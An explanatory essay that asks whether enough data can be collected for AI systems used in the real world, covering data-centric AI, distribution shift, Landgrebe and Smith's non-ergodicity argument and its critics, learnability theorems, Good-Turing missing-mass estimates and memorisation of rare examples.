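# Can enough data be collected for AI systems that work in the real world?

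## What does it mean to say that the data cannot be collected?

Most artificial intelligence in use today comes from machine learning, in which engineers give a program examples rather than instructions for each situation. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs fit the examples, and the result is called a model. A model's abilities depend heavily on what the examples contain, so anyone who wants one for a hospital, a road or a factory floor must first get suitable data. People disagree about whether this is always possible. Krinkin, Shichkina and Ignatyev (2021), three researchers in Russia, write in the abstract of *Co-evolutionary hybrid intelligence* that it is "fundamentally impossible to collect data for modeling complex objects and processes".

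The paper offers very little support for such a strong claim. Its whole argument is in the introduction, which states that models of economies, political systems, pandemics, climate change and the like need significantly more data. After a remark about existing computing capabilities, it concludes that an adequate data-centred model is fundamentally out of reach. The paper does not define "complex", gives no quantities, and does not explain why needing much more data makes the task impossible. The conclusion also changes from the abstract, where the claim is that nobody can collect the data, to the introduction, where it is that nobody can build the model. Most of the remaining pages concern the paper's alternative, in which people and machines develop together.

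A year later, two of the three made a much milder claim. In *Cognitive Architecture for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Intelligence* (2022), Krinkin and Shichkina list data first among five drawbacks of neural networks, but say only that it is "not always possible" to collect and label enough. They also grant that data gathered about an object over a long period can reveal regularities in its behaviour. In the abstract of a journal article, *Co-evolutionary hybrid intelligence is a key concept for the world intellectualization* (2022), all three complain about transparency and computational inefficiency but do not mention data collection. Hardly anyone would dispute that collecting enough data is "not always possible", but it is harder to establish when and why it is impossible.

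### From hand-written rules to data-centric AI

Researchers used to write knowledge down by hand as logical rules, but the systems were brittle and kept needing more rules. They called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and to get around it, much of the field turned in the early 1990s to programs that find regularities in data for themselves. *Did We Just Replace the ‘Knowledge Bottleneck’ With a ‘Data Bottleneck’?*, a post by Walid Saba that Communications of the ACM (2018) also ran in print, argues that the field merely swapped one bottleneck for another. Saba writes that data scientists spend almost 80% of their time preparing data, according to some studies, and that when the results disappoint, they blame the data and start another round.

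Saba thought the switch had brought no net gain, which now looks wrong. *Not Every AI Problem is a Data Problem*, by the Google researchers Rodchenko, Noy and Scherrer (2025), points to machine translation, where early rule-like systems struggled with context and language models trained on huge collections of text are now the standard. The 80% figure shows that data take a lot of work, not that they are unobtainable. But Saba's question, "Maybe not everything we want is in some data distribution?", is still worth asking.

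Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research lab and runs the company Landing AI, drew the opposite lesson from the same 80% figure. He launched a campaign for "data-centric AI" on 24 March 2021 with an online talk, *A Chat with Andrew on MLOps*. In a letter to readers that day, *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, Ng (2021) argued that if preparation takes up 80% of the work, then good data is the important part of the job. He described an AI system as code plus data. For decades researchers had competed on benchmarks, fixed datasets on which everyone tries to score higher by improving the code. Ng proposed that many teams, especially those with fewer than 10,000 examples, should leave the code alone and improve the data.

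The data-centric campaign was a response to scarcity, though some critics take "data-centric" to mean "enormous". Ng had once built a vision system from 350 million images. Hou (2021) reports in *This A.I. entrepreneur is working to bring machine learning to more industries* that when Ng asked the audience at a manufacturing conference how many images they had, most said about 50 or fewer.

By the end of 2021, Ng was describing a growing discipline of "systematically engineering the data" in *Toward Systematic Data Engineering*, with a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In *Data-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2022) define model-centric AI as concentrating on choosing the model's type, architecture and settings, and data-centric AI as concentrating on designing the data, generally with the model held fixed. They stress that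 the aim is more appropriate data, not simply more of it. The survey by Zha, Bhat and colleagues (2023), also called *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence*, extends the term to cover test data, prompts for language models, and maintaining data over time. It also separates "data-centric" from "data-driven", because a project can use data while all the effort still goes into the model.

Neither group wants to abandon work on models, and the techniques are mostly old. *What Data-Centric AI is Not*, by the Stanford lab Hazy Research, makes both points and adds that, in the lab's experience, writing an expert's knowledge into the data usually worked better than writing it into the model's code. The approach has since spread well beyond factories. *DataFlex* (2026), a software framework for training language models, brings together ten algorithms that select, mix or reweight training data. Krinkin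 and Shichkina use "data-centric" much more broadly than Ng does, to mean neural-network learning in general, so their objection applies to most current AI, whether or not the data was carefully engineered.

### The loop, and what it can repair

The day-to-day method is a loop, which Ng illustrates with the inspection of pills for scratches. A team collects photographs, people label each one "OK" or "defect", and the model trains on the labelled photographs. Then somebody looks for a pattern in the model's mistakes, a step called error analysis. In the slides for Ng's *The Data-centric AI Approach*, the pattern is disagreement among the labellers. When the photographs are sorted by scratch length, the labels switch back and forth between "OK" and "defect", so there is no consistent rule about length for the model to learn. The team then agrees on a length above which a scratch counts as a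 defect, adds borderline examples to the labelling instructions, relabels the photographs, and trains the model again. Ng told a Scale AI audience that a steel plant had used consistent labelling to solve in two days a problem that had lasted many months.

Relabelling, though, works on data that the team already has. Jakubik and colleagues call this refinement and distinguish it from extension, which means collecting new data to cover "blind spots". Claims that data are impossible to collect concern extension. Error analysis gives limited help with extension because it can find only mistakes that show up in the available examples. If a type of damage is missing from every photograph the team owns, the team won't see the model get it wrong until a pill with that damage goes through the machine.

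Cleaning can also make a gap worse. Ng advises teams to throw out bad examples, but a rare, genuine case can look very much like one. Jakubik and colleagues want tools that distinguish outliers, which a team should delete, from edge cases, which it should add more of. *What's the next frontier for Data-centric AI?* (Seedat, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of a stock market flash crash, which a trader recognises as a real event but an automated cleaner might remove as an error.

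A bit of notation helps to show what the loop leaves open. Malarkkan, Wang and Fu (2026), in *Vision*, write ordinary training as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L(f_\theta, D),$$

which means: keep the dataset $D$ fixed and find the model settings $\theta$ that make the error $L$ smallest. They propose to minimise over $D$ and $\theta$ together, so that the dataset becomes something to design. Taken literally, that has a silly solution, which is to choose a dataset so easy that any model fits it. The formula makes sense only with a standard from outside the dataset, and that standard has to be the cases the system will meet in use.

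### What the sample has to resemble

Suppose a supermarket wants a scale with a camera that recognises fruit and vegetables, so that customers do not have to look up a code. Staff take 10,000 photographs in one shop in September and label them. They train a model on 9,000 of these, the training set, and hold back the other 1,000, the test set, to check it on photographs it was not trained on. The model identifies 97% of the test set correctly.

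That figure is correct, but it applies only to September in that shop. The training distribution is how likely each kind of case is to appear in the training data, and the deployment distribution is how likely each kind is to appear in actual use. Any difference between the two is called distribution shift. The test set cannot reveal it here, because staff drew the training and test sets from the same pile.

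*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides shift into three main types, and the scale could encounter all of them. Label shift occurs when strawberries become common in June but look the same as always. Covariate shift occurs when new frosted bags change the pictures but not the right answers. Concept shift occurs when the shop moves one variety of apple to a new code, so the same picture has a different right answer.

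Coverage is how far the data include the situations that the system will meet and, for a machine that acts, the actions it will need. The September photographs cover apples well but may contain no asparagus, which another visit in spring would fix. The long tail is harder to cover because it consists of many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of what happens. If 300 oddities, such as a quince, a half-eaten banana or a toddler's hand, each turn up once in 10,000 weighings, together they account for 3% of weighings. A shop with 2,000 weighings a day would see about 60 of them, and a model that failed on them all could still score 97%.

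Some mismatches do much more harm than others. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. *Smart Data Portfolios* (2025) reports that classifiers that did well on the original could lose notable accuracy on the new set, even though the two were closely similar. But in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), images from two outside sites both differed greatly from a tumour classifier's earlier data, and the classifier got substantially worse at only one site. A different scanner or tissue stain registers as a shift whether or not it affects the diagnosis. Operators often have little besides such shifts to judge a system's performance by, because the correct answers tend to arrive late or never, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues note in *Counterfactual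 Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026).

Some shifts are also much easier to correct than others. *Available Guardrails* (2026) includes tests of a system that handles users' requests and may decline to answer. When requests outside its remit rose to 30% of the total, its precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) fell to 0.753. Reweighting for the new mix brought precision back up to 0.935, but the system then answered fewer than half the requests. When the right answers changed but the requests looked the same, reweighting had no difference in the requests to correct for. Fresh labels helped when this change was small, but when it was larger the recalibrated system declined everything. So a gap between the data and the world is not enough to show a failure. It also matters what kind of gap it is and whether the model's answers depend on it.

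### Four claims in one

"The data cannot be collected" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

Often, saying that data cannot be collected means that collecting them costs too much. Seedat and colleagues describe old industrial sites with few sensors, where safety rules and production demands limit when and where anyone can measure. In MIT Sloan's *Why it’s time for 'data-centric artificial intelligence'*, Ng describes tens of thousands of possible projects worth $1 million to $5 million each. Many would need their own system because every factory makes something different, and Ng says he cannot hire 10,000 engineers to build them. Judging a claim about cost requires prices and an estimate of what the finished system would be worth. Such claims can also go out of date. Rodchenko and colleagues note that cheaper sensors and cameras have made real-world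 data for robots and self-driving cars more abundant.

Rarity is a different obstacle, because spending more does not make a rare disease more common. Ng's examples are a condition with few X-rays because few patients have it, and a factory that has made only 50 defective phones. Seedat and colleagues give another example, labelled data on crises such as chemical spills. Ng thinks a small set of good examples may be enough. That seems plausible for defects that look alike, but much less so for spills, which may have little in common. Pooling records from many hospitals would help, but less than the number of records suggests, because a seven-year-old X-ray machine and a new one produce different images. The relevant evidence is how often the case occurs and how many examples a model needs to handle it.

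Other data are missing because nobody ever recorded them. Krinkin and Shichkina mention the professional golfer who cannot describe the pattern of a stroke and the radiologist who cannot say exactly how he or she works through an X-ray. Someone could still capture that knowledge by watching experts for long enough. Malarkkan and colleagues see a gap in the logs of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The logs record what happened but contain little controlled variation, so researchers often cannot use them to tell a cause from a coincidence. In their view, no improvement to the model can make up for that. Experiments might supply the missing variation. Rodchenko and colleagues observe that whole families of compounds remain underexplored in drug discovery. Some data do not exist yet, such as examples of a deception that nobody has invented. In all these cases,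 one has to ask whether anyone could record the data and, if so, whether they would be ready before the system needs them.

The most radical claim is that there is no stable distribution to sample from. Rodchenko and colleagues contrast translation with misinformation detection. Language changes slowly, so old text remains a good guide to new text, and it is easy to tell whether new data is the right kind. Misinformation techniques change quickly, so earlier patterns lose their value, and it is unclear what data would predict the next techniques. A larger archive would then describe a past situation more exactly. Fast change alone does not prove the claim, because the change may follow a pattern that a model can learn. Proving it requires showing that the estimates would not settle however long the observation went on. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have tried to show this for complex systems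 with the mathematics of non-ergodic processes, in which the long-run average along one history can differ from the average over all possible histories. Krinkin and colleagues need an argument of that sort to justify the word "fundamentally" in their abstract, but they argue from the amount of data and computing power that neural networks need, which is an argument about resources.

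## Is there a proof that data from complex systems can never be enough?

Landgrebe runs an AI company in Germany, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible "for a priori reasons of mathematics". By AGI they mean a machine that matches human intelligence, or that copes with the problems around it about as well as people do. They say the only way to build one is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. In their view, nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the human neurocognitive system is complex.

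The modelling step needs data because a neural network gets its settings from examples. Landgrebe and Smith write of "the impossibility of collecting representative samples" for human dialogue and ethics. Their October essay, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), restates the mathematics behind this claim in a few pages, which makes the reasoning easier to check.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. A jet engine may be complicated, but they call it a logic system if explicit equations capture its behaviour. In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists the book's seven marks of a complex system. Its elements and boundaries change over time. Different elements interact in different ways and can take on new functions. All four basic forces of physics are at work in it. A supply of energy keeps it from settling into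 equilibrium. The line between the system and its surroundings moves. It is chaotic, so small differences at the start can become large ones later. Finally, it is non-ergodic, the property at the formal core of Landgrebe and Smith's case.

### From ergodicity to the impossible sample

There are two ways to average something that changes over time, such as the temperature in a city. One can follow a single history for a very long time, or one can take all the histories that might have happened and average across them, weighted by their probabilities. In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved that the two averages agree for an ergodic system:

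$$\frac{f(x_0) + f(x_1) + \cdots + f(x_{n-1})}{n} \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[f] \quad \text{as } n \text{ grows}.$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting state, $x_1$ is the state one step later, and so on. The quantity of interest is $f$. Each step follows the same rule, which leaves the overall probabilities unchanged. The left side is the average along one history, and the right side is the average over all histories. A system is ergodic if it has no separate regions where a history could stay forever. More exactly, any set of states that no history enters or leaves must have probability 0 or 1. A process is non-ergodic with respect to some quantity if the average along one history never settles, or if it can settle on a value other than the average over all histories.

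The next step concerns learning. Training minimises the average error on $n$ examples,

$$\frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \cdots + \ell_n}{n},$$

where $\ell_i$ measures how far the model's answer to example $i$ is from the right one. Engineers use this figure to estimate the error they should expect in use. The usual guarantees for that estimate assume that the training cases and the later cases come from one fixed distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that a non-ergodic process breaks the assumption, because the deployment distribution $\mathcal{D}_1$ then differs from the training distribution $\mathcal{D}_0$. Human intelligence and its environment are both non-ergodic, in their view, and so it is "impossible to sample from a distribution generated by human intelligence adequately".

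They write the mismatch as $\mathcal{D}_1 \cup \mathcal{D}_0 \neq \mathcal{D}_0$. Distributions are not sets, so the formula needs interpretation. The natural reading is that the system will be used on cases that the training distribution did not contain at all. That is much stronger than distribution shift. For example, the distribution shifts when strawberries become more common at the supermarket in June, even if the September photographs already included a few.

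Landgrebe and Smith also answer a popular objection based on the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko and Kurt Hornik's group proved in 1989 that a neural network with a single, large enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, it seems to follow that some network can produce it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows only that suitable settings exist, not that training on finite data will find them. They add that it applies to a fixed function on a bounded domain, while the domains of complex systems are open and shifting, and they dispute that there is a stable function to approximate.

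They are right about all of this, and the theorem doesn't show that the data will suffice. But the theorem didn't guarantee success in machine translation either, and training worked there anyway, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that training will fail. Their main argument has the same weakness. It shows at most that the standard guarantee no longer applies, but concludes that success is impossible.

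### A gamble and a coin

The essay's worked example comes from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor is $(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05$, so wealth averaged over all possible histories grows by 5% a round. But a typical player gets about as many good rounds as bad ones. One good and one bad round together multiply wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, which is a factor of $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$ a round, or a loss of about 5%.

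Suppose every player starts with €100. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are €225, €90, €90 and €36. The average is €110.25, although three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about €13,150 because a few very lucky players hold nearly all the money. The typical player has 52 cents, and only about 14 players in 100 are ahead.

Wealth in this game is non-ergodic, but it is very easy to learn how the game works. Dividing each round's wealth by the previous round's turns the record into a list of 1.5s and 0.6s, which are independent draws from a fixed distribution. After 400 rounds, the share of 1.5s will usually be within five percentage points of one half, and a learner can use that share to estimate both the 5% growth and the 5% loss. A model that worked with raw wealth would have a harder time, because a player's wealth soon drifts into ranges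 it has never been in before, while the ratios only ever take the same two values.

Landgrebe and Smith concede that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", meaning that nobody should expect real complex systems to be as regular as this game. But then the example only explains what non-ergodicity is, and gives no reason to think that non-ergodicity prevents learning. To give such a reason, they would have to show that markets, conversations and brains have no equivalent of the ratios, that is, no description under which stable patterns appear. They assert this in the essay but don't prove it.

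A non-ergodic process can still be learned from its own past. Suppose a mint makes equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time, and somebody picks a coin at random and flips it forever. The average across all possible histories is 50% heads, but the share of heads in each history tends to 80% or 20%, so the process is non-ergodic. It doesn't change over time, though, because the probabilities for the next hundred flips are the same whenever one starts to watch. After 100 flips, an 80% coin will almost always have shown between 68 and 92 heads and a 20% coin between 8 and 32, so an observer can soon tell which kind it is. Even if the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1, 10,000 flips would usually be enough to estimate it to within a percentage point.

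One coin's record cannot show how the other coins behave. This is a problem for anyone who trains a system on one history and uses it on another, as a supermarket chain would if it moved the scale to a second shop. The remedy is to collect data from many shops rather than from one shop for longer. Non-ergodicity is a good reason to collect data this way, but it does not make collection hopeless.

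Distribution shift can also occur in an ergodic process. If fruit sales repeat the same twelve-month cycle forever and we start observing in a random month, the process is ergodic because every history spends equal time in each month. A model trained only on photographs from September will still meet a different distribution in June, but a year of photographs would solve that. The essay moves directly from non-ergodicity to a changed distribution, but a process can have either one without the other.

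### Does the model have to be that good?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, disputes the book's use of the word "impossible". The book's own example of mathematical impossibility is the halting problem, the task of writing one program that decides, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no such program can exist by showing that it would lead to a contradiction. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) finds no proof of that kind in the book and argues that it shows at most a practical limit, that nobody can model complex systems with the mathematics now available. Landgrebe and Smith had already argued in the book that overcoming this limit would need discoveries more far-reaching than calculus, and that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport calls this an appeal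 to authority and adds that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

Rapaport also doubts that a machine needs such a good model. For self-driving cars, Landgrebe and Smith ask for the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers do not offer that, and Rapaport would settle for fewer serious accidents in total. All models leave things out, which is partly why they are useful. A balloonist, for example, flies perfectly well without tracking the atoms in the hot air. Rapaport tends to treat "adequate" as "perfect", which is unfair, since Landgrebe and Smith ask only for predictions accurate enough for the task. But this concession makes their claim harder to prove, because they have to show, task by task, that the achievable accuracy falls short of the required accuracy.

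One argument that data can never be enough is that the errors of an approximate model grow exponentially. This is a serious problem for long forecasts of chaotic systems, but it matters less for a system that keeps observing its surroundings. A driver, for example, makes a rough prediction of the next few seconds of traffic and then looks again, so small errors have little time to grow.

The book's claims about conversation have not held up well. Rapaport quotes its claim that nobody could "even begin to collect" the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. By 2023 he thought that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though he denied that it understood anything. There are far more possible conversations than anyone will ever record, but the number of possible cases does not determine how many examples a learner needs. Children learn to multiply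 from a few pages of exercises, even though there are about $10^{40}$ pairs of twenty-digit numbers.

In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith call language models computable partial models of a complex system. They predict that machines will fail on sequences absent from the training material. This is hard to reconcile with the new mathematical results that AI systems have proved. They also say that the failings of today's benchmarks are not evidence for their thesis.

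Simon's review separates two arguments in the book. One is that people cope with the world's complex systems, and that a machine could do so only with adequate models. Simon replies that if coping means doing as well as someone with an adequate model of a hurricane or a stock market crash, people do not cope. If it means getting by with rough and often mistaken approximations, machines can do that too, and computer models are arguably the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) treats the coping argument as an argument that brains are not computers. Landgrebe and Smith have since replied that this is not their argument. Yet the 2026 essay states that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", so they still need to explain why a brain can do this without a full model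 and a machine cannot.

Landgrebe and Smith's other argument is that emulating a particular brain would require knowing the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles. Nobody will collect those data, but Simon distinguishes between copying an individual and making another thing of the same type. Meteorologists may never predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, an engineer who wants human-level intelligence needs something of that type, not a replica of a particular person. Simon grants that this does not show such a machine can be built. He also thinks that artificial systems can have the seven features themselves. For instance, the training of a neural network is non-ergodic, because it can get stuck in one region of possible settings and never visit the others.

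### What a learner needs from the world

Some theorists have dropped the assumption of a fixed distribution and asked when learning is possible. In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) allows the cases $X_1, X_2, \ldots$ to come from any process. An unknown rule assigns the right answer to each case. The learner sees the first $n$ cases with their answers, then predicts the answers to the rest, and it succeeds if its long-run average error tends to zero as $n$ grows. It must succeed whatever the rule is, so it can't assume anything about the rule in advance.

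Hanneke proved that this is possible exactly when

$$\lim_{k \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[\hat{\mu}(A_k)] = 0$$

for every sequence of sets $A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq \ldots$ that shrinks to nothing. Here $\hat{\mu}(A)$ is the long-run share of cases that fall in $A$, or the highest level to which the share keeps returning if it never settles. An equivalent version is easier to picture. Sort all possible cases into a list of kinds, which may be endless, in any way you like. After $n$ cases, some kinds will not have turned up yet. Learning is possible if the share of the future that belongs to those unseen kinds shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, however the kinds are drawn.

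This condition does not require ergodicity. Every stationary process meets it, including the coin from the mint. A process is stationary if its probabilities don't depend on when you start watching. Averages don't have to settle either. Hanneke describes a process that produces one kind of case twice, then another kind 6 times, then the first kind 18 times, and so on, with each block three times as long as the last. The share of each kind swings between about a quarter and three quarters forever. But there are only two kinds of case, so a learner that has seen both has seen everything the process can produce.

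The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, … fails the condition because every case is new. If the answers can be anything, the answers for the first million numbers don't help predict the next one. But if the rule is "odd or even", a learner that tries simple rules first will find it almost at once. So when a process fails the condition, a learner that assumes nothing about the answers can't learn it, but one that starts with a suitable assumption may be able to.

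These theorems offer engineers limited reassurance. They concern what happens as $n$ grows without limit and give no figure for how much data is enough. The average error can also tend to zero while the learner keeps making rare, disastrous mistakes. The theorems assume that the right answer to a given case never changes, so they don't cover the apple variety that the supermarket moved to a new code. Common methods can also fail on processes that are learnable in theory. Hanneke constructs one on which the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answer of the most similar past case, keeps failing, and notes that similar constructions work against most methods in common use.

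Hanneke also proved that, when there are infinitely many possible cases, no statistical test can reliably determine from the data whether a process is learnable in this sense. An engineer therefore cannot use past records to certify that the world will stay learnable. Landgrebe and Smith need a theoretical argument to show that markets or conversations are not learnable, because records of them cannot establish this either.

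A learner that keeps receiving right answers while in use can handle more kinds of data than a learner that stops learning. Suppose one kind of case turns up once, then a second kind twice, a third four times, and so on, and no kind ever comes back. A model that stops learning after a while will soon face only unfamiliar cases. A very simple model that learns the right answer after each prediction makes at most one mistake per kind, which is 10 mistakes in the first thousand or so cases and 20 in the first million. In *Universal Online Learning*, Blanchard (2022) worked out exactly which processes allow this kind of learning and found a single method, a variant of nearest-neighbour, that succeeds on all of them. That result assumes that the answer depends only on the case. *Universally Consistent Online Learning with Arbitrarily Dependent Responses* (2022) poses as an open problem whether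 one method can do as well without that assumption.

Regret bounds go further and assume nothing about where the cases or the answers come from. Suppose a learner can consult $N$ forecasters. It gives each one a weight, follows a forecaster picked at random in proportion to the weights, and lowers the weight of every forecaster that turns out to be wrong. Regret is the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best single forecaster. With a suitable rule for lowering the weights, the expected regret after $T$ predictions is at most

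$$\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}},$$

even if an opponent who knows the method fixed the whole sequence beforehand. With 100 forecasters and 10,000 predictions, that is about 152 extra mistakes, or 1.5 per 100 predictions. Over a million predictions it falls to about 0.15 per 100.

But the best forecaster may be useless. If the answers are fair coin flips, every forecaster is wrong about half the time, so the learner has very little regret even though it predicts no better than chance. The learner also needs the right answer after every prediction, which a hospital or a bank may not get for years. Every mistake counts the same, so a fatal crash could be one of the 152 mistakes the bound allows. The bound also compares forecasters on the sequence that actually occurred, but a car that had braked earlier would have met different traffic afterwards.

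*Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes the book's claim about open-ended change, that complex systems produce a "constantly changing, evasive distribution". The essay finds the book unconvincing but grants that there is "something to" the complexity arguments.

Such a distribution would defeat every learner only if new kinds of cases kept arriving at a rate that does not fall off, earlier cases were no guide to the new ones, and corrections came too late to help. Landgrebe and Smith make the first condition plausible for some systems, such as markets, but they do not establish the other two. Human success is evidence against them. People are also small compared with the world they live in, the starting point of the "big world hypothesis", yet they often carry over something useful from old situations to new ones. A real impossibility theorem would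 have to state its conditions explicitly, as Maximilian Nickel's theorem about passively recorded data does.

### Uses that nobody can list

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman made a different case for impossibility in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They start from affordances, the opportunities or obstacles that things present to an agent with goals. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open paint tins, prop up windows and scrape off putty, and someone facing a new problem may find a use nobody has thought of. They argue that nobody can list all such uses in advance, and that algorithms therefore cannot handle them. They conclude that only organisms can discover and exploit new affordances, so AGI is out of reach for AI research in its current algorithmic form. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) argues more broadly that agency and cognition are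 fundamentally not computational.

The premise is convincing, and it implies that no dataset of labelled uses will ever be complete. But the fact that nobody can list every use does not show that no algorithm can find new ones. A program can produce a new English sentence without a list of all English sentences. Similarly, a robot can work out that an object can prop up a window without having that use in its data, if it can estimate that the object is long and stiff enough and then try it. It will miss many uses, as people do.

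Roli and colleagues could reply that the robot still works with measurements and movements that its designers chose. It does, but people also work with the senses and muscles they were born with, and combine them in new ways. Roli and colleagues' argument is stronger when applied to goals. An organism has to keep itself alive, so it has its own reasons to care whether a window stays open, whereas a robot's designers decide what counts as success. This may well be an important difference between organisms and machines, but it does not show that a robot with a given goal cannot find a new way to reach it.

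## How much data does it take to cover rare cases?

Independent draws from one fixed distribution always meet Hanneke's condition, because the share of future cases that are of a kind not yet seen shrinks to zero as data accumulates. The condition doesn't set a rate for this, and for rare cases the rate determines whether collecting enough data is practical.

Take an event that happens on average once in 10 million miles of driving. If every mile carries the same small chance $p = 10^{-7}$, independently of the others, the chance of never meeting the event in $N$ miles is

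$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-N/10{,}000{,}000}.$$

If a rare case comes up once every 10 million miles on average, a fleet that has driven 10 million miles still has a 37% chance of never having seen it. That chance falls to 5% after 30 million miles and to 1% after 46 million. The fleet would have to drive a billion miles to collect 100 examples on average, and the actual number would usually be between 80 and 120. At 25 miles an hour, driving a billion miles would take about 46 years for 100 cars running day and night, or 13 months for 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day.

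Many kinds of rare events happen on roads. If there are a thousand kinds, each occurring on average once every 10 million miles, about 368 of them will not have occurred after 10 million miles of driving, and about 10 will still not have occurred after 46 million.

### The chance that the next case is new

The total probability of all kinds that have not yet appeared in the data is the missing mass. It sounds impossible to estimate, since it concerns exactly what nobody has seen. But Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on the problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts, and their answer is very simple. Count the kinds that appear exactly once, $K_1$, and divide by the number of cases:

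$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{K_1}{n}.$$

This works because a case picked at random from the $n$ cases can be treated as if it arrived last. It would have been new only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the data. So the share of cases that are the only one of their kind estimates the chance that the next case will be new.

The supermarket scale had 300 oddities, each turning up on average once in 10,000 weighings. After 10,000 weighings, staff should expect to have seen about 110 of them exactly once, which gives an estimated missing mass of 1.1%. They should also expect to have missed about 110 others, whose combined probability is 1.1%, matching the estimate. Staff could reach this figure without knowing how many oddities exist. Geneticists use similar estimates to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

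The estimate depends on what people choose to count as a kind. Treating a bruised banana and a half-eaten one as different kinds raises the estimate, and treating every photograph as its own kind makes it 100%. The missing mass also weights kinds by how often they occur, not by how much harm they do.

How fast it falls depends on the shape of the tail. Suppose the $j$-th most common kind has probability $p_j = c\,j^{-a}$ with $a > 1$, a power law. After $n$ cases, the kinds that have probably appeared are those with $p_j$ above about $1/n$, which means those up to rank $k \approx (cn)^{1/a}$. The rest add up to

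$$\sum_{j>k} c\,j^{-a} \approx \frac{c}{a-1}\,k^{-(a-1)} \;\propto\; n^{-(1-1/a)}.$$

| Exponent $a$ | Missing mass falls as | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $n^{-2/3}$ | 32 times as much |
| 2 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 times as much |
| 1.2 | $n^{-1/6}$ | 1,000,000 times as much |

With $a = 2$, about 0.7% of the probability is unseen after 10,000 cases, 0.07% after a million, and 0.007% after 100 million. The scale's distribution has a tail that ends, so its unseen probability falls much faster, from 1.1% after 10,000 weighings to 0.02% after 50,000. By 100,000 weighings, every possible case has probably appeared.

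An engineer who keeps recalculating $K_1/n$ as data come in can see which pattern the tail has followed so far. The estimate is good on power-law tails. The convergence rate in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) implies that it should be off by only a few per cent of its value after a million cases with $a = 2$. It fails by that standard on tails that thin out very fast, such as one where each kind is half as common as the one before. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator works for every distribution. Failure on these fast-thinning tails is less worrying because they leave very little unseen.

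### Is one example enough?

Under the missing mass, a kind counts as covered once it has appeared. Whether a single example helps depends on the learner, and *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that a learner has to memorise these single examples to be accurate. In Feldman's model, a class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, for instance one species photographed from one angle. The learner can't predict well on a subpopulation until it has seen a member. An example counts as memorised if the learner labels it correctly after training on it but probably wouldn't have otherwise.

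If a subpopulation appears once among $n$ examples, its true frequency may be around $1/n$, so that it will come up again and is worth remembering, or it may be an outlier that will almost never recur. A learner can't tell which from one example, so it can catch the useful cases only by memorising the outliers as well. Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and a learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner. Jakubik and colleagues want data-cleaning tools that would tell outliers from edge cases, but the data alone can't show which of the two a one-off example is, so someone who knows the subject has to decide.

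*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the theory by training 2,000 models on random 70% portions of ImageNet and comparing models that had seen a given photograph with models that had not. By the paper's threshold, the models memorised about 32% of the training photographs. Removing all of these lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random set of the same size. For 1,298 test photographs, about 2.6% of the test set, a single memorised photograph made a significant difference. The effect is real but not large in this dataset. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, calls it unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

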